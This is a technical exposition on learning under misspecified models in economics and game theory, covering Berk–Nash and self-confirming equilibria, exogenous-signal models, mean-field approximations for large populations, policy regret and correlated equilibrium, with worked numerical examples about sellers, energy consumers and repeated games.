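Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer thinks its chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergences of these hypotheses from the truth are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 fits best. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the data are nearly 800 times as likely under 0.6 as under 0.3, and this ratio tends to grow exponentially with more tosses. Berk proved in 1966 that an observer who updates by Bayes' rule eventually puts all its probability on the best-fitting hypotheses, even if all of them are false. If two hypotheses fit equally well, such as 0.25 and 0.75, the observer's belief keeps swinging between them.

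For a single agent, a policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief about $\theta$ such that

1. every action the agent uses is optimal given the belief, and
2. the belief gives positive probability only to values of $\theta$ that minimise $K(\theta, a)$, averaged over the actions in proportion to how often the agent uses them.

The average includes only actions the agent takes. In a game, each player must meet both conditions, and the true distribution $P$ also depends on what the other players do.

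The seller's output of 6 is such an equilibrium. Let $\varepsilon$ be normal with variance 1. The true price at output $q$ is then normal with mean $12 - q$, the seller's hypothesis is normal with mean $m$, and

$$K(m, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(12 - q - m)^2.$$

When $q = 6$, this reaches its minimum of zero at $m = 6$. Given $m = 6$, the best output is 6, so both conditions hold.

The seller with two batch sizes shows how little a best fit can mean. If it tosses its coin and still believes that the price is $m$ plus noise of variance 1, the average divergence is

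$$\tfrac{1}{4}(8 - m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(4 - m)^2,$$

which is smallest at $m = 6$. At that belief either batch is optimal, so the coin toss is a Berk–Nash equilibrium as well. But the divergence is now 2. The seller expects prices close to 6, and they cluster around 4 and 8 instead. Even marginal consistency fails, although no other value of $m$ would do better. In the SEBEU, the seller at least expects both clusters.

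The agent may also know that it has influence but misjudge its size. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. It knows that sales fall linearly with price, but it considers only slopes between 3 and 3.5 and intercepts between 33 and 40, when the true line has a slope of 4 and an intercept of 42. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes the intercept is 40 and the slope is $10/3$. It then expects to sell about 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, which would bring in the same revenue. In fact, the low price brings in an average of 68 and the high price 20.

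In another of their examples, the agent's action changes which data it sees. A buyer offers a price for an item, and the owner accepts if the price is at least what the item is worth to them. The buyer treats the average value of what it buys as exogenous. For illustration, suppose owners' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every item is worth 30 more to the buyer than to its owner. At an offer of 20, the buyer trades a fifth of the time and gets items worth 40 on average. Because it assumes items would be worth 40 at any offer $a$, it expects to gain $(a/100)(40 - a)$, which is highest at 20, so it stays there and gains 4. An offer of 30 would attract items worth 45 on average and gain 4.5, but the buyer expects that offer to gain only 3.

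Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions, signals and outcomes has a Berk–Nash equilibrium if randomised policies are allowed. They assume that the set of hypotheses is compact and that every hypothesis has others arbitrarily close to it that give positive probability to everything that can happen. The usual proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't work because the set of best responses may not be convex. They instead add small random disturbances to the payoffs, find a fixed point among beliefs, and let the disturbances shrink to zero.

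### How much has to match

One more change to the seller's problem separates these requirements. The seller can again choose any output, but in a random half of the periods each unit costs an extra 4. The seller learns its cost before choosing its output and sees the price only afterwards.

| What the seller gets right | Output at low and high cost | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
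| The price taken alone (SEBEU) | 7 and 3 | 5 and 9 | 10.5 |
| The price at each cost level (as in an EEE) | 6 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 13 |
| The effect of its output on the price | 4 and 2.67 | 8 and 9.33 | 17.3 |

In the first row, the seller expects an average price of 7 every period, which is correct overall. It produces a lot when its cost is low, which is also when the price turns out to be low. In the second row, it keeps a separate average for each cost level, as an EEE agent does for each of its own states. (In the set-up of Hamed and colleagues, an action affects the signal one period later, so the row illustrates their condition but is not an instance of it.) Its output still averages 5, but it makes 6 units instead of 7 when its cost is low, which is when it was overproducing most, and 4 instead of 3 when its cost is high. Its profit rises because the gain in low-cost periods outweighs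 the loss in high-cost ones.

An EEE agent remembers signals but not its own past actions, so its model needn't reflect how the signal varies with those actions, except where they have left a trace in the agent's state. The model also needn't capture every pattern in the sequence of signals, whereas a SEBEU player must know them all. The two requirements overlap, but neither implies the other.

Kalai and Lehrer's 1995 subjective equilibrium requires joint consistency. As Arslan and Yüksel describe it, each player's beliefs must agree with everything that happens along the path of play, including correlations between the player's own strategy and the signals. Players at a Nash equilibrium meet this requirement because their beliefs are right, so a game with a Nash equilibrium also has a subjective equilibrium of this kind. But beliefs about actions a player never takes can be wrong, so the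 energy consumers who all stayed switched off for fear of a high price also meet the requirement.

The outputs of 7 and 3 fail this test because the seller doesn't expect a price near 5 when it makes 7 units. The outputs of 6 and 4 can pass. A seller with those outputs correctly expects an average price of 6 when it makes 6 units and 8 when it makes 4, but it attributes the difference to its cost level and thinks that making 4 units in a low-cost period would still bring a price of 6. A model can therefore match every frequency in the records, including those that involve the seller's own actions, and still be wrong about the effect of those actions.

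In self-confirming equilibrium, a closely related idea from game theory, beliefs must be correct on the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo stress that such wrong beliefs needn't involve a misspecified model. A seller that considers every possible value of $b$ but has always made 6 units can't tell an average price fixed at 6 from one that equals 12 minus its output. If it settles on the fixed price, it makes the same mistake as the seller with the exogenous model. Making a different number of units for a while could correct its mistake, but the seller with the exogenous model has no other hypothesis to switch to.

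### Would a reasonable agent notice?

Arslan and Yüksel argue that players at a SEBEU cannot discover their mistake in treating signals as exogenous unless they actively probe, because the signals, viewed in isolation, follow exactly the distribution the players expect. Kalai and Lehrer also require the correlations between signals and actions to match the players' beliefs. Arslan and Yüksel acknowledge this, but consider it arguably more appropriate to let players ignore those correlations in applications such as household energy control, where each unit has a negligible effect on the price and lacks the information or sophistication to account for it.

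The answer is convincing for the seller that always produces 6, since an output that never varies can't be correlated with anything. It is much less convincing for the seller that tosses a coin. That seller unintentionally varies its output every few periods, so it could find the correlation just by comparing its outputs with its prices. It could also notice the error from its profits alone, which average 12 when it expects 16. The gap of 4 is the size of the covariance between output and price, which the seller assumes is zero. Arslan and Yüksel's answer therefore depends on what the agent compares. An inexpensive heating controller may well never compare its own use with the price, but a firm with an accountant probably would.

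Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge a similar limit in their own theory, which assumes that agents never suspect that their model is wrong. They think this assumption suits a bias that people don't recognise in themselves, but not the many agents who know that their models are approximations.

Noticing a correlation doesn't show what causes it, though. In one example, a very large number of households buy energy at a price equal to their average use, and each is too small to affect that price. Using $a$ units is worth $10a - a^2/2$ to a household on a cold day and $6a - a^2/2$ on a mild one. The two kinds of day are equally common and come at random, and households decide how much to use before they see the day's price. In a SEBEU, they expect the price to average 4 on either kind of day, so they use 6 units on cold days and 2 on mild ones. The price is therefore 6 on cold days and 2 on mild ones.

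Each household's use is now perfectly correlated with the price, although no household influences the price. The households correctly treat the price as exogenous to them, but they wrongly assume that it is independent of their local weather. Because of this error they gain 6 a day, while a household that used 4 units every day would gain 8. The error persists however many households there are. Arslan and Yüksel's existence theorem covers such cases, because it allows any dependence among the random shocks. A household that noticed the correlation should learn to expect higher prices when it is cold, but it would be wrong to conclude that its own heater was driving up the price.

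Esponda and Pouzo give an example of that opposite mistake. An instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second. The instructor's comments have no effect and the two performances are independent, so a poor first performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. If the instructor criticised every below-average performance and praised the rest, the next performance would be about 0.8 standard deviations better on average after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. The instructor doesn't account for this regression to the mean and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. In the Berk–Nash equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some above-average performances, and the students' results keep supporting the belief.

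## How much is lost when the agent's influence is small

A wrong model can lead to only a small loss. If a seller affects its price only slightly, ignoring that effect leads it to choose an output close to the best one, and the profit it loses is smaller still.

### One seller

A seller that produces $q$ units at cost $q^2/2$ and faces the price $12 - bq + \varepsilon$ earns an average profit of $12q - (b + \tfrac12)q^2$. The maximum average profit is $72/(1+2b)$, at $q = 12/(1+2b)$.

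With the exogenous model, the seller comes to rest where the price it expects, $m$, equals $12 - bm$. It then makes $12/(1+b)$ units and earns $72/(1+b)^2$. Its loss is

$$\frac{72}{1+2b} - \frac{72}{(1+b)^2} = \frac{72\,b^2}{(1+2b)(1+b)^2}.$$

| $b$ | Best output | Output at rest | Best profit | Profit at rest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.76 | 11.88 | 70.59 | 70.58 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.91 | 60 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
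| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |

At $b = 0.1$ the seller makes 9% too much and loses less than 1% of its profit.

The square in the formula comes from the shape of the profit curve. At its resting point, the seller believes that a small change in output would leave its profit unchanged, but another unit would lower the price of all $q$ units, so true profit falls there at a rate of $bq$ per extra unit. As the seller cuts its output, this slope shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the best output. The profit it could recover is therefore the area of a triangle, half the slope at the resting point times the distance to the best output. At $b = 1$ the slope is 6 and the distance is 2, so the loss is 6. When $b$ is small, the slope and the distance are both close to $12b$ and the area is close to $72b^2$, so halving the influence cuts the loss to about a quarter.

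As a share of the best profit, the loss is $b^2/(1+b)^2$. If the cost is $cq^2/2$ instead, the share becomes

$$\left(\frac{b}{b+c}\right)^2,$$

so what matters is the size of $b$ relative to $c$. With $b = 0.1$, the seller loses 0.8% of its profit if $c = 1$ but 25% if $c = 0.1$. A seller whose costs barely rise with output reacts strongly to any error in the price it expects, and even a slight influence can then be expensive to ignore.

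### Many sellers

Now let $N$ sellers, each with cost $q^2/2$, share a market in which the price is 12 minus their *average* output, plus noise. If they all take the price as given, each supplies as many units as the price it expects. Their expectation is correct only at a price of 6, whatever $N$ is, so each makes 6 units and earns 18.

Suppose one of them drops the assumption while the others go on making 6 units. Writing $\beta = 1/N$ for its influence, it faces an average price of $6 + 6\beta - \beta q$. Its best output is $6(1+\beta)/(1+2\beta)$, and it gains

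$$\frac{18(1+\beta)^2}{1+2\beta} - 18 = \frac{18\beta^2}{1+2\beta}.$$

| Number of sellers | Best output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5.94 | 0.0018 |

With a hundred sellers, the gain is a ten-thousandth of the seller's profit. Almost any expense on measuring $\beta$ would exceed it.

The gain doesn't always shrink this fast. In Arslan and Yüksel's energy example, a consumer that starts to account for its influence can gain up to $1/N$. For a hundred consumers that is 0.01, more than five times the seller's gain. The difference lies in the curvature of the payoff. For a seller with cost $cq^2/2$ that makes $q_0$ units at the resting point, the gain is

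$$\frac{(\beta q_0)^2}{2(c + 2\beta)}.$$

When $c$ is much larger than $\beta$, the loss is nearly proportional to $\beta^2$. When $c = 0$, the loss is $\beta q_0^2/4$, which is proportional to $\beta$. The energy consumer has $c = 0$ because every unit is worth the same to it. If it uses 2 units, the formula gives a loss of exactly $1/N$.

### A theorem for large populations

Game theorists call a set of policies an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only their own policy. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit the idea to Radner, who wanted to model oligopolistic firms that optimise only approximately.

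Arslan and Yüksel prove that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a number of players beyond which any SEBEU, where each player is right about its signal's distribution but wrongly takes it as exogenous, is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The players need not be identical. The main conditions are these:

- The signal depends on the players only through aggregate statistics, such as their average state and average action.
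- One player's effect on these statistics vanishes as the number of players grows, and small changes by everyone together move them only slightly.
- The random shocks to different players are independent of one another and of the shocks to the environment.
- Costs, dynamics and policies vary continuously, with the same limits on how sharply they vary for all players. Costs are bounded, and if the game never ends, the players' discount factors stay below some number less than 1.

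The proof compares the payoffs $U_i$ and $W_i$ from the previous section, which leave out and include the player's effect on the signals. Arslan and Yüksel show that in a large game the player's history is nearly the same either way, whatever policy it tries. The two payoffs therefore differ by at most some small $\eta$ for every policy at once. For any alternative $\tilde\sigma_i$,

$$W_i(\tilde\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \le U_i(\tilde\sigma_i, \zeta_\sigma) + \eta \le U_i(\sigma_i, \zeta_\sigma) + \eta \le W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) + 2\eta.$$

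The middle step is the SEBEU condition. The player can therefore gain at most $2\eta$ by switching, and this bound shrinks to zero as the population grows.

In their two-period heating game, the controller's best reply approaches that of a price-taker as the number of houses grows. In the second period, a price-taking controller uses 2.5 extra units to warm a house that is 5 degrees too cold. A controller that accounts for its effect on the price adds 2.27 units in response to the cold with ten houses and 2.48 with a hundred. Its best reply also depends on its own earlier use, but this dependence shrinks to zero as the number of houses grows.

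The households in the previous section do not meet the independence condition because their weather was correlated. Even when the population is large enough to make their error about their own influence harmless, their error about how the price varied with the weather can persist.

The theorem doesn't establish how many players are enough. In the examples above, the gain falls as $1/N^2$ for the sellers and as $1/N$ for the energy consumers, but it can fall much more slowly in other games.

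### Mean-field equilibrium

A large literature reaches similar conclusions by starting with an infinite population. In a mean-field equilibrium, as Djete and Touzi describe it, each agent optimises against a given path of the population's states or actions, and the agents' best policies must produce that same path. A single agent in an infinite population has no influence on an average, so its exogenous model is correct. This is why Arslan and Yüksel can show that a SEBEU is also a Nash equilibrium and a mean-field equilibrium in a linear model with infinitely many identical players.

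An agent that follows a policy designed for infinitely many agents makes two errors when there are only $N$. It ignores its own influence, which is usually of order $1/N$, and it ignores chance fluctuations in the population, which are typically of order $1/\sqrt N$ and average out only as $N \to \infty$.

The second error can reduce a seller's profit more than the first. Suppose each seller's output varies independently around 6 with a standard deviation of 2, so the average output has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt N$. If a seller knew the price would be $6 + d$, it could make $6 + d$ units and earn $d^2/2$ more than by making 6. This gain averages about $2/N$. With a hundred sellers, that is 0.02, over ten times what a seller loses by ignoring its own influence. A SEBEU player knows how widely the price varies but may not be able to predict today's price.

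Djete and Touzi report that Huang, Malhamé and Caines bounded the gain from switching at order $1/\sqrt N$ for a broad class of games in continuous time. The bound can be tighter in more specific models. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) studies traders around a change in the membership of a stock index, with each trader's effect on the price shrinking as $1/N$. If all of them use their mean-field trading schedules, each trader's gain from switching is at most of order $1/N$. This guarantee covers play from the start of the game, but not a trader's decision after someone has already departed from the schedule.

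Most of these results bound only the average gain across agents. An average gain of 0.01 across a thousand agents could mean that one agent can gain 10 and the others nothing. Djete and Touzi prove stronger bounds that hold for every agent, whatever its starting position. Under weaker assumptions, their bound covers only agents that start within a certain range, but this range widens as the population grows and eventually includes nearly every agent.

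### Oblivious firms

Economists who study whole industries use a related idea. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics With Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) model firms that enter, exit and invest to improve their products. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, where each firm's best policy depends on its own quality and on how many competitors currently have each level of quality. With 20 firms and 40 quality levels, storing one such policy would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

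In an oblivious equilibrium, a firm bases its decisions only on its own state and the industry's long-run average, so the difficulty of computing its policy depends on the number of quality levels, not the number of firms. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) also uses the word "oblivious" for players that hold the population constant when they plan, and notes that if everyone does so, the players' states evolve independently. This independence allows individual ups and downs to average out.

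An oblivious firm can still have market power over its product, even though it ignores current news about its rivals when it decides how much to invest. Weintraub and colleagues do not rule out that all firms keep some of this power even in the limit.

Weintraub and colleagues show that oblivious policies need not be nearly optimal, even when there are many firms. An industry may have thousands of firms and still be dominated by one, as they say of Microsoft in software, and a policy that doesn't track that firm will do badly. Their theorem therefore requires a light-tailed distribution of firm sizes, which roughly means that very large firms account for little of the market. It also assumes that shocks hit firms separately, not the industry as a whole. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Industry Dynamics*, connect this result with models of infinitely many firms and need a similar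 condition on the tail.

A weighted version of the sellers' market shows both problems that a large seller creates. Suppose one seller has half the industry's capacity and a hundred others share the rest equally. The price is 12 minus the industry's average output per unit of capacity, and each seller's cost per unit of capacity is half the square of its output per unit. At the resting point, the large seller loses 2.25 in profit per unit of capacity by ignoring its influence, as it would with only one rival, while each small seller loses less than 0.0005. But if the large seller's output moves up and down by 2 per unit of capacity, the price moves by 1. A small seller that bases its output on the long-run average price then earns about 0.5 less per unit of capacity each period than one that anticipates the large seller's changes.

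The number of firms is a poor guide to how well the approximation works in practice. Weintraub and colleagues report one example in which it worked although the four largest firms had nearly the entire market, and another in which it failed until there were over a thousand firms. Its accuracy depends on both the firms' sizes and how strongly their profits respond to one another.

### Influence that accumulates

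An action can have a small effect on the next signal and a large effect on all later signals taken together. Suppose each unit the seller sells lowers the next period's price by 0.1, perhaps because buyers put some of it in storage, and the effect keeps 90% of its size from each period to the next. If the seller makes $q$ units every period, the price settles at

$$12 - (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots)\,q = 12 - q.$$

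The long-run slope is 1, ten times the effect on the next price. A seller with the exogenous model settles at 6 units and earns 18 per period, as before, but a steady output of 4 units would eventually earn it 24.

The gain from lower output takes several periods to appear. If the seller cuts its output from 6 to 4, the price is still 6 in the first period and profit drops to 16. Over the next five periods, profit is about 16.8, 17.5, 18.2, 18.8 and 19.3. The seller doesn't make up its early losses until the seventh period. A seller that tried the lower output for three periods and compared profits would conclude that it had been right to make 6.

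How much the accumulated effect should change the seller's behaviour depends on its patience. With discount factor $\delta$, one more unit today reduces the value of later sales by $\lambda q$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{0.1\,\delta}{1 - 0.9\,\delta},$$

and the best steady output is $12/(2 + \lambda)$. A seller with $\delta = 0.5$ should settle at 5.74 units, so the exogenous model misleads it very little. At $\delta = 0.9$ the figure is 4.85, and as $\delta$ approaches 1 it falls to 4. Checking that an action hardly moves the next signal is therefore not enough for a patient agent.

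In this example the effect of each unit fades, and the total is large only because it fades slowly. In some populations, deviations grow. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, measure how much an agent can gain by switching when $N$ agents use a mean-field solution. If the population never amplifies a deviation in the distribution of its states, the gain in a game that never ends is at most of order

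$$\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^3\sqrt N}.$$

Even this favourable bound grows quickly as the agent becomes more patient, since the factor $1/(1-\delta)^3$ rises from 1,000 at $\delta = 0.9$ to 1,000,000 at $\delta = 0.99$.

They show what amplification can do with a game that has six states and two actions, in which agents keep gathering on the left or on the right. Where an agent goes next depends on where the others are, and near an even split, a small majority leads to a larger one. With infinitely many agents, the split stays exactly even. With $N$ agents, chance produces an imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$, which in the proof grows about fivefold every two periods. With a million agents, this imbalance starts at about one in a thousand and becomes substantial within about eight periods. Soon everyone is on the same side, and a policy designed for an even split does badly from then on. In a game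 of $H$ periods, an agent's loss grows in proportion to $H$ unless the number of agents is at least of order $2^H$, so each extra period can double the number of agents needed.

In games without an end, the loss can shrink as slowly as $N^{-\log_2(1/\delta)}$. At $\delta = 0.9$, halving this loss takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times as many when the loss falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

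Yardim and colleagues constructed these as worst cases, and the initial disturbance comes from chance, not from an agent's action. But a population that amplifies chance imbalances could amplify one agent's push in the same way. Yardim and colleagues also note that the problem does not arise in many models, because the population affects the agents' rewards but not how their states change. An energy price that affects bills but not the weather fits that description better than a bank run does.

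### Small agents with a large joint effect

With a hundred sellers, each moves the price by only 0.01 per unit, but together they lower it from 12 to 6. If they all cut their output to 4, the price would be 8 and each would earn 24 instead of 18. Each seller therefore loses 6, the same as when there is only one seller, but the gain to a seller that alone corrects its model has fallen to 0.0018.

It would be a mistake to blame most of that loss of 6 on the exogenous model. If all hundred sellers accounted for their own influence, and each did the best it could given the others' outputs, they would make 5.97 units and earn 18.18. They would still overproduce, from their own point of view, because each seller bears only a hundredth of the fall in price that its output causes. (Buyers, of course, prefer the lower price.)

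When all the sellers drop the exogeneity assumption, each gains 0.18, about a hundred times what one seller gains by dropping it alone. This is because each seller cuts its output only slightly, and most of the benefit goes to the others. A seller can therefore reasonably leave its own mistake uncorrected, even though the mistake has an effect on the market worth measuring when everyone makes it.

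A change that reaches all the sellers also makes their price estimates unreliable. The price is almost exogenous to each seller, but it depends on their combined output. Suppose a new machine halves a seller's costs to $q^2/4$, so the seller wants to make two units for every unit of price. If only one seller in the hundred gets the machine, it will make nearly 12 units and the price will still be about 5.94, close to its old estimate of 6. If all of them get the machine and plan on a price of 6, they will make 12 units each and drive the average price to zero. Their estimates will match the average price again only when they expect a price of 4 and make 8 units each.

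Small individual influence doesn't guarantee that the group will be stable either. In a model with linear dynamics and no final period, Arslan and Yüksel point out that the whole system cannot be expected to be stable just because each controller stabilizes its own part while treating the shared signal as an outside input. Each controller reacts to a signal that the others' reactions are changing. Arslan and Yüksel can guarantee stability if the signal affects the players' states and costs weakly enough, which a large population alone doesn't ensure.

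## Strategic errors: what is lost against others who respond

A single opponent who watches and answers every move can react to an agent far more than a price set by thousands of sellers reacts to any one of them. To deter an opponent, reward it or teach it what to expect, an agent usually has to accept a loss now and recover it through the opponent's later moves. An agent that treats those moves as unaffected by its own actions predicts the loss without the recovery.

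### Defecting against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose they play round after round, the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 3 a round, which is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. If it always defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 14$. If it defects once and then always cooperates, the total is worth 29.3. Always cooperating is best here, and at any discount factor of at least 2/3.

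An agent with an exogenous model reaches the opposite conclusion. If it thinks the opponent will cooperate this round with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ from defecting. Defecting looks better by $1 + p$, which is positive for every $p$. The agent may let $p$ depend in any way on the opponent's past moves, but in its model its own actions today never change a later $p$, so it defects whatever it believes about the opponent.

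Suppose the agent had cooperated for a hundred rounds before it started to plan this way. Its records contain a hundred cooperative moves by the opponent, so it expects defection to be worth 50, but it gets 14. The opponent unexpectedly starts defecting, and the agent lowers its estimate of $p$ until it expects nothing but defection. From then on all its predictions are correct. It believes that the opponent always defects, and it will see no evidence to the contrary as long as it keeps defecting itself.

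The agent could still repair the relationship by cooperating once while the opponent defects. It would give up 1 in the current round and receive 3 in each later round, for a total value of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 10 for defecting forever. The exogenous model accounts for the immediate loss but omits the later payoffs.

The opponent also has a problem, because its threat to retaliate doesn't deter an agent that sees no connection between the retaliation and its own behaviour.

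Here the agent would need to remember only one more thing, its own last move. If it predicted the opponent's next move from that, it would have only two cases to track, and if it got both right it would cooperate and earn 30. Dudebout's models use only past signals, but Dudebout lists adding the agent's own actions as future work.

### Two kinds of regret

The usual measure of regret in repeated games also treats the opponent's moves as exogenous. It compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the *same* sequence of opponent's moves. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the alternative action.

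Over a hundred rounds against tit-for-tat, without discounting, the two measures disagree completely:

| | Agent always defects | Agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Earned | 104 | 300 |
| Best single action against the recorded moves | 104 | 500 |
| Best single action if the opponent responds | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary regret | 0 | 200 |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |

The agent that always defects has no ordinary regret, although it earns almost 2 a round less than it could have. The agent that cooperates earns as much as it can, but its ordinary regret is 2 a round, because each of the opponent's hundred cooperative moves counts as a missed chance to earn 5.

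Many learning algorithms guarantee that ordinary regret per round shrinks to zero. Whenever an agent cooperates, defecting against the same move would have earned at least 1 more, so its ordinary regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated. An algorithm with this guarantee must therefore cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, whoever the opponent is. *The Learning Approach to Games* (2025) makes the general criticism that changing earlier actions would typically change what others do later.

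Low policy regret is harder to guarantee. An opponent could decide whether to cooperate forever or defect forever based on the agent's first move, which the agent can't take back. Arora and colleagues show that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, but that some can if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds. The agent then has to repeat each action long enough to see the response. If it switches between cooperating and defecting every round against tit-for-tat, cooperation seems to earn 0 and defection 5. If it switches every ten rounds, cooperation averages 2.7 and defection 1.4.

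### Correlated equilibrium without a manager

Two agents with exogenous models can still coordinate to a limited extent. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) describes the relevant concept, correlated equilibrium, as a generalization of Nash equilibrium and credits it to Aumann's 1974 work.

*A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) explains it through a manager who draws a suggested action for each player from some joint distribution and shows each player only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from a suggestion while the others follow theirs. Let $\rho(a,s)$ be the probability that the manager suggests $a$ to one player and $s$ to the others, and let $g$ be that player's payoff. The condition is that, for each player, each suggestion $a$ and each alternative $b$,

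$$\sum_s \rho(a,s)\,[\,g(a,s) - g(b,s)\,] \ge 0.$$

The hawk–dove game shows what the manager adds. Two players contest a prize, and each either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). With payoffs chosen for illustration, a player earns:

| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Plays dove | 6 | 2 |
| Plays hawk | 7 | 0 |

Suppose the manager picks one of three pairs of moves with equal probability: both players play dove, only the first plays hawk, or only the second plays hawk. A player told to play hawk knows that the other will play dove, so it follows the suggestion and earns 7 instead of 6. A player told to play dove thinks the other is equally likely to play dove or hawk, and expects 4 from dove and 3.5 from hawk. Both players therefore comply and average 5. Without a manager, the only Nash equilibrium in which they behave alike has each playing dove two-thirds of the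 time, and they average 4.67.

Dudebout and Shamma (2014), in *Exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria in perfect-monitoring repeated games yield correlated equilibria*, prove that players with exogenous models can reach a correlated equilibrium without a manager to coordinate them. An empirical-evidence equilibrium is exogenous if each player's model leaves out that player's own actions, and monitoring is perfect if every player sees exactly what the others did. Under these conditions, the combinations of moves that the players make over many rounds form a correlated equilibrium of the game played once.

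The reason begins with the agent's planning problem. In a repeated game with no states to carry over, an agent with an exogenous model expects its action to affect nothing but today's payoff. When its memory of the others' moves is $z$, it therefore takes an action $a$ such that, for every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_s \mu(z)[s]\,[\,g(a,s) - g(b,s)\,] \ge 0.$$

Consistency makes $\mu(z)[s]$ the true frequency of $s$ when the memory is $z$. Any randomising that the agent does at that point is independent of what the others are about to do. If $\pi(z)$ is how often the memory is $z$, and $\sigma(z)[a]$ is how often the agent then plays $a$, the pair $(a,s)$ therefore occurs with frequency

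$$\rho(a,s) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma(z)[a]\,\mu(z)[s].$$

Multiplying the inequality by $\pi(z)\,\sigma(z)[a]$ and summing over all memories gives exactly the condition for a correlated equilibrium, with the agent's memory serving as the private suggestion. In a two-player game, moves can be correlated only if both players have a memory. If one player has none, its moves are independent draws, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

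Dudebout and Shamma also use hawk–dove as their illustration. With the payoffs above, two simple rules reproduce the manager's three pairs. Player 1 copies player 2's last move. Player 2 counts the dove moves it has seen since player 1 last played hawk, and plays hawk if the count is odd. Wherever they start, they soon fall into a cycle:

| Round of the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
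| First | dove | dove | 6 and 6 |
| Second | dove | hawk | 2 and 7 |
| Third | hawk | dove | 7 and 2 |

Player 1 finds that player 2 always plays dove after a hawk move, and plays dove or hawk equally often after a dove move. Given these frequencies, its best choice is hawk in the first case and dove in the second, and it plays accordingly. Player 2 finds that player 1 always plays dove when the count is odd, and plays dove or hawk equally often when the count is even, so player 2's rule is also optimal under its own model. Both players receive an average payoff of 5.

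The arrangement depends on the players' short memory. If player 1 remembered the last two moves, it could tell the first round of the cycle from the second, and it would play hawk in the first. Short memory keeps the players ignorant here, which the manager had to do by hiding the other suggestion.

Each player could also do better against the other's actual rule. If player 1 played hawk every time, player 2's count would stay at zero, player 2 would always play dove, and player 1 would earn 7 a round. If player 2 played dove every time, player 1 would copy it, and player 2 would earn 6. Neither player can work this out, because each expects the other to follow the same pattern regardless of its own actions. The theorem gives an equilibrium of the game played once, so it doesn't show that these policies are good replies in the repeated game.

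The theorem also excludes outcomes that players who foresee responses can sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting beats cooperating against either move, so the condition forces $\rho$ to be zero wherever a player cooperates. No exogenous equilibrium of this kind therefore contains any cooperation, although two patient tit-for-tat players can sustain it in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In hawk–dove, no correlated equilibrium gives the two players more than 5.25 each on average. Players who foresee responses could get 6 each by agreeing that whoever plays hawk first will face hawk from then on. An offender would gain 1 in that round and lose 4 in every later round.

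Deterrence fails in a similar way. Suppose an opponent plays hawk until it has met hawk three times running, and plays dove from then on. An agent with an exogenous model sees only hawk moves and gives way each time, for a total of 20 at a discount factor of 0.9. Fighting would earn nothing for three rounds and 7 a round afterwards, for a discounted total of 51.

### Two sellers

In some markets, an agent profits from slightly underestimating its own influence, because others adjust to its behavior. In the cases discussed so far, ignoring that influence has only done harm.

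Let two sellers, each with cost $q^2/2$, face an average price of $12 - q_1 - q_2$. In the Nash equilibrium, where each knows its own effect on the price and takes the other's output as given, each makes 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 13.5. Now suppose seller 1 believes that an extra unit lowers the price by $k$, when it really lowers it by 1. Seller 1 estimates the rest of the price equation from its records, as the exogenous seller does, and its output settles at $24/(5+3k)$. Seller 2 knows the market and produces its best reply, $(12 - q_1)/3$.

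| $k$ | Output of seller 1 | Output of seller 2 | Price | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 8.64 |
| 2/3 | 3.43 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 13.71 | 12.24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

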